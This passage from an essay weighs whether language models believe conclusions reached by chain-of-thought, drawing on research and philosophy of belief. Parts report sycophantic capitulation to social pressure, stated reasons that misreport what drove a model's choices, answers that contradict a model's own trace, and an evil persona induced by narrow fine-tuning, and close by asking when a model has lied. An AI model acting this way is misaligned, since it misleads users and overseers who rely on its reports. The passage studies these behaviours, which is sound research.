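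The passages came from Wikipedia, so SEAL's notes record what a model has read more than what it has worked out. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, came closer to training a model on its own conclusion. The task was to identify a hidden rule about three whole numbers from 24 possibilities. A program chose informative yes-or-no questions and combined the answers, using the model's estimates of how likely each answer would be under each rule. The result was not entirely the model's own conclusion, because the program combined the answers.

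Saka then tried two ways of putting the rule into the weights. The first was to train Qwen3 8B 20 times on the sentence stating the rule. The model could then recite the sentence perfectly, but its AUC when judging new sets of numbers was 0.50, the same as guessing. The second was to show the model the rule, record its judgments on a range of examples, and train it to make the same judgments without seeing the rule. Over 100 games, its AUC on new examples was 0.83, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in the prompt.

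So a model can repeat a trained conclusion without being able to use it. The comparison favours the second method, which used many varied examples while the first repeated a single sentence. But more variety doesn't always solve the problem. Balesni and colleagues' models were trained on 30 wordings of each fact and still couldn't combine two new facts directly.

Wording also mattered when Saka trained models on ordinary facts. Qwen3 4B completed the trained sentence every time but answered a reworded question correctly only half the time. After learning 30 facts in a row, it got 23% of the reworded questions right, and its score on school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of that drop came from the model leaving out the marker that introduces its final answer, but the score still fell from 86% to 72% under more lenient grading. Training on judgments did almost no damage of this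 kind.

### Learning to skip the steps

Other researchers train models to give direct answers to problems that used to require written steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write every step and then gradually removed them. If $x$ is the problem, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the tokens of the steps and $y$ is the answer, then after removing $s$ tokens they minimize

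$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

For $12 \times 34$, the model initially writes $48 + 360$ before the answer, 408. As $s$ grows, it has to produce 408 with less written working, and eventually with none.

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of the same model. One copy is given the problem and a reasoning trace, while the other is given only the problem and is trained to match the first copy's token probabilities. The first two rows below are from Deng and colleagues, and the last two from Kalwar and colleagues. All the tests used problems that were not in the training data.

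| Task and model | No trace, without this training | No trace, with it | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 9-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| School mathematics, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| School mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| Graph colouring, Qwen3 4B | 29% | 12% | 92% |

The multiplication result is the most impressive, because GPT-2 Small is tiny and couldn't learn the task from questions and answers alone. The training gave it a procedure that works for new numbers, which is more than a stored conclusion. In the formal terms of Dietrich and colleagues, the model behaves as if it had gained a large set of tailored rules that each take one step.

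Qwen's 92% is less clear because, by Kalwar and colleagues' figures, the trained model still wrote almost 300 tokens per problem, which is enough for visible working. In graph colouring, where the task is to colour a network so that no two connected points match, the answers shrank to about 70 tokens and accuracy fell below the untrained model's. Success at skipping the steps seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu (2024) tried to train the results of several multi-step methods into direct answers, and the news site The Decoder reported that this failed for chain-of-thought.

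Even a successful result may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, define internalization as a change in weights that lets a model match the output of a slower procedure on every input, in fewer steps. They trained small transformers to keep a running total that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, and then removed the written totals. As the models absorbed more of the steps, their accuracy fell on sequences generated differently from the training sequences. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this drop to shortcuts that work for familiar sequences. A model trained this way might give direct answers that match its reasoned answers on ordinary questions but not on unusual ones.

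### Errors that training preserves

Training can store a mistake in the weights as easily as a correct conclusion. In the francium example, the method rejected the seed because the model assigned a fairly high probability to Tesla having died at 86. If the model had assigned the same probability to 87 instead, accepting the seed would have scored $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.486$ and rejecting it 0.324, so the method would have trained the model on two false statements that support each other. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their method may perpetuate hallucinations in some areas.

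A reward for the right answer doesn't prevent this either. A model might misremember that Tesla died in 1942, subtract 1856 to get 86, and correctly answer radon, element 86. Reinforcement learning would then make the false date more likely, along with the rest of the trace. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a related pattern in small models that learned to solve puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves. On harder ones, it brought out correct moves that had been missing, but it also strengthened incorrect moves more often.

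A mistake in the weights is hard to find, but it may not be permanent. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. Correct conclusions would fade in the same way.

### Whether the model has changed its own mind

Someone could accept all these results and still object that training is something done to a model. If a surgeon altered a person's brain so that they woke up believing the element was radon, we wouldn't say the person had changed their mind. Hofweber and colleagues similarly describe training as an outside intervention.

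One reply is that people don't control how their brains store a conclusion either. A lasting change seems to count if it depends on the reasoning in the right way. By that standard, Deductive Closure Training with the model's own seeds has a reasonable claim to count, because different judgments by the model would have led to different training. Reinforcement learning with an outside checker has a weaker claim, because even if the model found the argument for francium entirely convincing, the update would still push it towards radon.

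Fan, He and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the reply in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of test runs. The model had to diagnose what was going wrong and use code to write new values into the weights, without gradients or an optimizer. The surrounding software tested each edit on problems the model couldn't otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

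In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Two of the edits significantly improved its accuracy on 490 new problems, from 57.2% to 61.3% in one case and 63.8% in the other. The 9B model in the same family, which worked without the final check, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Here the model chooses the change through its own reasoning and can reject one that the evidence doesn't support. That answers much of the objection, although people still chose the goal and built the tools. But the edits mainly addressed a habit. The original model often ran out of tokens before finishing, and it once repeated the same sentence 549 times. Fan and colleagues did not test whether a model could use this method to revise a belief about the world. The reasoning model's weights also stay fixed during the session, and the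 edit affects only the test runs and any model deployed afterwards. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, one instance decides on the change, and later instances start with it.

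## What the evidence implies for attributing beliefs

Few models edit their own weights, so most conclusions they reach by reasoning are never stored there. Suppose a model is asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and it reasons its way to radon. In later sessions, with no stored notes, it gives "radon" in 20 of 100 direct answers and in 90 of 100 answers that follow a reasoning trace. When asked for each fact separately, it answers immediately that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. The 20 and 90 are invented, but GPT-4o had an even wider gap between direct and reasoned answers on two-hop questions.

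Whether this model believes that the Tesla element is radon depends partly on what a belief is and partly on what "this model" refers to.

### Belief as a good prediction

According to interpretationism, a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a rational agent with that belief and suitable desires. Smolin and Wilder take this formulation from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, tie beliefs to patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole, so we can't determine what it believes from a single answer.

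Language models sometimes make up a new name for a new thing, and no human author can have given that name its meaning. This is hard to explain if a model only passes on what people wrote, as a library or a photocopier does. The puzzle led Lederman and Mahowald to the idea that models have beliefs and intentions, which would explain it simply.

We can apply interpretationism to the radon model by comparing how well three hypotheses predict its answers. Each hypothesis gives a probability that the model will say "radon". The last two columns show the expected Brier score (squared error). Lower scores are better.

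| Hypothesis | Predicted chance of "radon", direct | Predicted chance, after a trace | Score if half the answers are direct | Score if 5% are direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it in every context | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Believes it in no context | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Accepts it only after a trace | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The last hypothesis, context-bound closure, does best in both columns. But when nearly every answer follows a trace, the simpler hypothesis, that the model believes the conclusion, does almost as well. Interpretationists care about simplicity as well as accuracy, since an interpretation has to be usable. They could reasonably say that a model believes the element is radon in a product where thinking is always on, but that the same weights don't support that belief in a product that answers immediately. Anyone who thinks of belief as a fact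 about the weights would find this odd.

Smolin and Wilder's results are the best evidence that this kind of interpretation works, since one inferred degree of belief predicted a strong model's answers to many prompts. But Smolin and Wilder did not compare answers given with and without a reasoning trace. The radon model could do well on their test by reasoning before every answer, and still get four out of five questions wrong when it answers without reasoning first.

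Interpretationism also requires believers to be rational, but an ideally rational agent that believed both premises would not need a chain of thought to reach the conclusion. To predict the model's failures when it answers directly, an interpretationist has to add that it can work out only so much before it starts to answer. One such limit seems harmless, and we make similar allowances for people. If every type of question needed a different limit, the predictions would come mostly from the limits, not from the attributed beliefs.

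In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model pursuing goals. They find model behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. By their standard, the radon model should not only answer correctly but also act on its conclusion, for example by choosing an airtight container when a game requires it to store the Tesla element.

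The philosopher David Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whatever is going on inside. This leaves open whether language models have real beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) cites his admission that this standard is easy to meet, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some quasi-beliefs. Congdon objects that a single instruction, such as to act as a villain, can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and that a state so easily reversed is better described as a prediction about the current text.

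The objection is weaker in the radon case than in the villain case. The model's answer about radon does depend on context, but it appears when the context contains steps that support it, and we want beliefs to respond to reasoning. However, the model can't retain the answer without those steps.

### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) defines belief by what a person is disposed to do, think and feel. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will typically say so, look there when they want one, conclude that there is beer in the house, and be surprised to find none. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster a dispositional stereotype. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and a person has the belief to the extent that they match the stereotype in the ways that matter at the time.

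The radon model matches part of the stereotype. When it has room to reason, it names radon and would probably correct someone who said francium. It usually can't name the element immediately, and probably can't immediately say that the Tesla element is a gas. Nobody has tested, for this kind of question, the separate matter of whether it would say yes to "Is it radon?"

The stereotype includes feelings, such as surprise, which makes the account hard to apply to any language model. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide that Robots "Believe"* (2025), Schwitzgebel suggests that it will be practical to credit some AI systems with "belief*", meaning belief without any commitment to consciousness. The radon case is no clearer for belief*, because the behaviour is mixed too.

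It is harder to say whether the model's failures when answering directly should count against it at all. Schwitzgebel allows that some failures to express a belief are excusable. If speaking would set off a bomb, Joe's silence about his beer isn't evidence that he doesn't believe it is there. A ban on written reasoning might seem similar, because it prevents the model from showing what it can do.

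But the bomb doesn't affect Joe's other dispositions. He can still think about the beer and plan around it. Schwitzgebel excuses a failure when it is limited to a narrow range of circumstances, and he considers a failure to reason correctly a weaker excuse than physical incapacity. Before the radon model has written the steps, it fails at everything that depends on the conclusion. So the ban on reasoning is at most a partial excuse, unless a probe or a yes-or-no question shows that the model had the answer all along.

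Schwitzgebel would probably call this an in-between case, in which it isn't quite right to say either that the model believes the conclusion or that it doesn't. Several of his human examples are similar:

- Ellen sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but correctly uses *anarquista* as masculine when the situation calls for it. She would withdraw the general claim if such a word came to mind.
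- Someone gradually forgetting an old phone number may no longer be able to produce it, but can still do so with a prompt, and later may only recognise it in a list.
- A child learning a new skill can often use it only with prompting or a suitably arranged environment, which psychologists call scaffolding.

The scaffolding example fits a reasoning trace best. But a child usually needs less support with practice, while a model with fixed weights will need the trace just as much the hundredth time.

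In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel argues that degrees of belief can't capture such cases. Ellen is confident of one thing about Spanish nouns in some situations and of the opposite in others, so it would be wrong to call her 60% sure. Similarly, averaging the radon model's 20% and 90% gives 55%, which doesn't describe it in either condition.

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often act as if they weren't. He concludes that what someone judges at a particular moment can differ from how they are generally disposed to act, and that sincerely judging something doesn't guarantee believing it. In the first session, the sentence "so it is radon" in the trace is the nearest thing the model has to such a judgment. It shows what the model concluded at that point, but we have to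 look at the rest of the model's behaviour to see how widely it acts on that conclusion.

Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, rejects the dispositional approach. Representationalists instead take a belief to be an internal state with a certain content, and dispositions to be only its effects. Moore thinks they can explain in-between cases by recognising that people store beliefs in different formats. This fits the two-hop experiments surprisingly well, since a model may store a name in different forms for output and for input. On that account, the radon model has two clear beliefs in formats that don't connect, rather than a half-belief about the Tesla element.

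Describing the formats is more useful to an engineer because it suggests where to intervene, while the dispositions matter more to a user deciding whether to trust a quick answer. Schwitzgebel says that which account is better depends on the purpose.

### A belief or a readiness to form one

Most of what a person believes at any time is not in their thoughts. You believed that Paris is in France while you were asleep last night. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief. In 1994, Robert Audi distinguished it from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. For example, most people have never considered whether 7,214 is greater than 6,093, but would say yes as soon as someone asked.

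Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe by how a person reaches the answer. A person retrieves a dispositional belief from memory, but someone with only a disposition to believe has to form the belief first. By this test, the radon model has only a disposition to believe, because when it succeeds, it does so by writing steps that form the conclusion. Its 90% success rate shows that the disposition is strong, but it doesn't show that the model has stored the conclusion as a belief.

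The test is harder to apply to the 20 direct answers that were correct, because the network may have retrieved a stored answer or combined the premises internally. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by editing the weights so that the model outputs 87 as Tesla's age at death. If its direct answers then changed from radon to francium, it was probably combining the premises each time. If they remained radon, it had probably stored the conclusion separately. The edit would have to change the age without damaging anything else, which existing methods don't guarantee.

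I doubt that the distinction is too strict for language models just because they compute every answer, including Tesla's age.

 Tesla's age doesn't depend on the model first reaching some other answer, and the Tesla element does.

Anyone who counts a readiness to form a belief as belief needs to limit how much reasoning the model can use to form it, and any limit will be somewhat arbitrary. The radon example takes two steps of reasoning, but a strong model may also be able to prove a difficult theorem in 50,000 tokens, and few people would say that it believed the theorem before it started.

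### Information that guides one task and not another

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true. In 1982, he explained this by saying that his beliefs came in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. When he noticed the conflict, he brought the fragments together and changed his mind.

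Robert Stalnaker used the same idea to explain how people can learn from reasoning even when it gives them no new facts. A person may have two pieces of information in separate fragments and put them together by working through an argument. The radon model seems to do this when it writes a trace.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea by using an access table to list the information a person has available for each task. Someone may be stumped when asked for an English word that ends in "mt", yet immediately agree that "dreamt" does. They have the information for the second task but not the first, and we don't need to say whether they have it overall. An access table for the radon model might look like this.

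| Task in a new session | Information that guides the answer |
|---|---|
| Say how old Tesla was when he died, at once | He died at 86 |
| Name element 86, at once | It is radon |
| Name the Tesla element, at once | Usually not enough to reach radon |
| Name the Tesla element, after a trace | Usually both facts and the conclusion |
| Say yes or no to "Is the Tesla element radon?", at once | Unknown |

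This describes the case better than a plain yes or no, and it shows an evaluator which tests are missing. Fragmentation also explains how the model can hold both premises without the conclusion. That is hard to explain if a believer has a single set of beliefs that includes everything those beliefs imply.

An access table can describe any behaviour if every surprising failure gets its own row, but such a table doesn't predict behaviour. It becomes informative when a few general rows, such as "two-hop questions linked by a year, no trace", correctly predict answers to questions that weren't used to build it.

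Fragmentation also works differently in people. After Lewis noticed the conflict about Nassau Street, the correction presumably stayed with him. In the radon model, the reasoning trace connects the two facts for one session, but they are separate again in the next. Lewis's theory allows for this, but such temporary corrections aren't why fragmentation seems so natural as an account of human belief.

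### Four standards for an internal state

Representationalists ask whether some state inside the network counts as the belief. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model can store information in a state that is neither knowledge nor belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* frames the problem as finding the set of features that would make a state in a language model a belief.

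Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, cite them as a reason not to rely on a single statement from a model. In brief, the standards are:

- Accuracy: the state generally tracks the truth on matters where we would expect the model to know it.
- Coherence: it treats logically related claims consistently.
- Uniformity: it represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
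- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Accuracy has little bearing on the radon case because it is judged over many claims, and one missing conclusion hardly affects it. The model's state after the trace probably meets the standard of use, since its later answers in the session draw on "radon". In the direct session, the model falls short on coherence because it accepts the premises but not the conclusion. But the coherence standard can't distinguish a model that never formed the conclusion from one that accepts it in a form the researcher's probe can't read.

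That makes uniformity the most important standard here, although it has to be extended. Herrmann and Levinstein apply it across subjects, so a truth probe fitted to geography should also work on chemistry. The radon case requires a probe that works both with and without a reasoning trace. If a probe fitted to contexts that contain reasoning shows no acceptance of the radon conclusion in a direct session, either the model does not accept the conclusion there or it encodes truth differently in that context.

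A study by Lampinen and colleagues, discussed in Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), supports the second possibility. In that study, the direction that separated claims a model treated as true from those it treated as false depended on the character the model was playing. Before using a probe on radon, researchers should check it on simple facts that the model accepts both with and without a reasoning trace, such as Tesla's age. If the probe detects those facts in both conditions but detects the conclusion about radon only with the trace, that is good evidence that the conclusion is new.

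### The model, the instance and the persona

So far "the model" has meant both the weights and the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin compare the main candidates for the entity that has the beliefs, including several from Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. The last column applies each candidate to the radon example.

| Candidate | What it is | The radon conclusion |
|---|---|---|
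| Model | The network's design and weights | Leaves it unchanged |
| Physical instance | Hardware running the model | One machine may serve a conversation that has reached radon and another that has not |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Has it until the session ends |
| Thread | A series of instances that pass on one conversation | Has it, even if another model takes over |
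| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance with a single persona | Has it until the persona changes |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind one persona in every conversation | Has it in one conversation and lacks it in another |

Chalmers prefers to treat a thread as the believer. A thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. He rejects the model because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently in different contexts. He rejects physical instances because a provider may send successive messages in one conversation to machines in different places.

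Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances to threads, stressing how much information passes between tokens inside the network. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at token 101 can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Another model can't use those numbers and has to compute its own from the transcript, so Beckmann and Butlin argue that a new mind takes over when the model changes.

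Before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had an internal feature for "rabbit", the word the line would end on. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would have the words so far but not the plan, and might end on "habit".

For the Tesla question, whether the conclusion carries over to a new model depends on when the switch happens. If the first model has already written "radon", the next one can read it, and the thread and virtual-instance views differ only on whether the same believer continues. If the first model has settled on radon internally but written only "Tesla died at", that conclusion is lost, and the new model has to work out the rest itself.

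The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that a transcript and similar weights are too weak a connection to support a lasting mind, and that the character a user seems to talk to is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree, arguing in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that such characters may have minds. Congdon goes further than Birch in one respect, suggesting that threads, if they exist at all, exist for only one token at a time.

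These disputes about what counts as the believer matter less for a written conclusion than for feelings or plans, because the transcript preserves the conclusion for later answers to use. In arithmetic experiments by Kudo and colleagues, models seemed to take a value from where the text had last stated it. But a believer that lasted for one token could not use a conclusion such as "radon" to answer a follow-up question, and that kind of later use is much of the reason for attributing beliefs at all.

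### Whether a persona can carry the belief

Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable character with broadly consistent beliefs, values and traits. Developers train models to adopt the persona of a helpful assistant. Researchers can make a model adopt an "evil" persona by training it on something as narrow as insecure code. Long conversations can also bring out a persona that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers calls Aura.

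In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen3 32B a conversation in which it had taken on a persona called Aura, then shifted the stored activity from its own earlier replies by about 15% towards the assistant persona. They asked the model who it was ten times with the edit and ten times without it. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. The text was the same in both cases, so at least part of the persona persisted through stored activity. They describe the results as preliminary.

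The same persona can appear in many conversations, so it might seem able to hold a belief across contexts. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the television series *Pantheon*, in which a company runs several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind and wipes their memories every day. Each copy has the same skills and temperament, and viewers naturally think of them all as him.

The example also shows why a persona doesn't help with radon. If the engineer solved a puzzle yesterday, he has to solve it again today. Beckmann and Butlin accept that beliefs don't carry over between conversations on the model-persona view, and call this a significant disadvantage. They also accept that one persona could believe a claim in one conversation and its opposite in another. They don't find this much stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain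 both.

That defence works less well for reasoned conclusions, because two isolated conversations can't affect each other the way a person's earlier belief can affect a later one. We can plausibly attribute recurring values and habits, such as patience or caution, to a persona. In the radon case, the most natural choice is to attribute belief in the conclusion to the instance and belief in the premises to the model or its usual persona, because the premises turn up in every session.

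### Notes and Otto's notebook

In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. In a parallel case, a woman, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

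Clark and Chalmers count the entries in Otto's notebook as beliefs because he always has it with him, uses it constantly, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them without checking. They didn't mean that a person believes everything in their bookcase. Otto also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they were less sure this was necessary.

Suppose a program saves the note "the Tesla element is radon". If it loads the note into every session and the model relies on it, the parallel with Otto is close. If a search finds the note only when the user's wording happens to match, the note fails the condition of easy access. If the model checks the note with a new chain of thought before using it, it treats the note as evidence rather than as something it already believes. Many real memory features probably fall in between, since they select and summarise what they save.

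Even in the best case, the believer is the larger system of model, notes and software. Without his notebook, Otto is still a person with a continuous life who wants to get to the museum, so it is natural to call the belief his. When notes are the main thing connecting a model's sessions, it is less obvious what the belief would belong to.

In the discussion of *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, Kenneth Aizawa distinguishes using the conditions to define memory from using them to define dispositional belief, and denies that they work for memory. The distinction is useful for software because a note may record a conclusion without the system yet believing it. For example, if a saved note reads "francium" but each new instance works out radon and overrules the note, the system remembers francium but doesn't seem to believe it.

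### How far people are similar

People also fail to draw conclusions from what they know, as Ellen and Lewis did. Many people who know Tesla's dates and the periodic table would need a moment to reach radon. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivial implications, so on his view, failing to believe a consequence before thinking about it isn't a fault. The radon model's need to write out the steps is therefore no reason to deny that it has beliefs.

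The comparison fails once the reasoning is over. In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Harman observed that people rarely keep track of their reasons. They remember that a theorem is true long after they have forgotten the proof. He discussed experiments in which people kept believing something about their own abilities after learning that the researchers had made up the test results it was based on.

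Conversely, the radon model keeps the grounds, because both premises are in its weights, but loses the conclusion. A person in the same position would be like a mathematician who wakes every morning with her axioms and skills intact, no memory of yesterday's theorem, and a 90% chance of proving it again by lunch. We would say that she can work out the theorem, but few of us would say that she believes it before she has proved it again.

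A model with a saved note is more like an ordinary person, since the conclusion remains after the reasoning is gone. Both also have the same weakness, since a belief can persist after its grounds are found to be bad.

Models may also hold well-established beliefs less firmly than people do. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested 16 models on five claims, such as that the Earth is round and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. People usually hold on to claims like these even when they can't answer an argument against them. In some conversations, models abandoned the claims in response to social pressure and general sceptical arguments, without being given any real evidence against them. In one approach, the user established that they and the model were friends, said that friends trust each other, and then claimed that Barcelona was the capital. Some models,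 including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, accepted this.

Finding such a conversation doesn't show how often models give in, and the newer models resisted some of the pressure that had worked on older ones. The study also covers only what happens within a conversation. A fresh session with the same weights discards bad conclusions along with good ones, so the model would be as likely to answer "Madrid" as it was before, whereas a person whose friend had talked them out of that answer might stay mistaken for years.

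### What an evaluator can infer from one trace

A single trace that ends in "radon" shows an evaluator that this instance produced an argument for radon. Later answers in the same conversation will probably agree with that conclusion, but models under pressure from a user sometimes give an answer that contradicts their own trace.

The trace also shows that the weights can lead to radon, but says little about how often. If a model reaches radon in all of $n$ independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least

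$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model reaches a conclusion in its only attempt, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on how often it would reach that conclusion is only 5%, compared with 86% if it does so in 20 out of 20 attempts. All of these attempts would use chain-of-thought, so even a perfect record would show only how reliably the model derives the conclusion again. To find out whether the model accepts the conclusion without a reasoning trace, the evaluator also needs answers the model gives without reasoning first, including yes-or-no answers.

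The reasons in the trace need to be checked separately. Freedman and Toni had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and other qualities. A simple statistical model fitted to each language model's choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones. But the quality the language model named as most important was the one that best explained its choices only 61.0% of the time.

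With thinking on, the match between stated reasons and choices improved in all nine comparisons for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3 14B. It got worse in all three for Ministral 3 14B, but that model uses different weights with thinking on and off. Some of the mismatches must also come from the statistical model, which only reconstructs how the choices were made. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that the reason a model gives is the one that decided its answer.

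This matters most when an evaluator accuses a model of lying. As Smolin and Wilder note, deception means knowingly misleading someone, so the charge depends on what the model believed. If a model writes in its trace that the element is radon and then tells the user it is francium, the evaluator has some evidence that this instance did not believe its answer. If the model says "francium" in another session, where it had to answer at once, the earlier trace is no evidence of a lie. The evaluator would need to show that the second instance also accepted radon when it answered.
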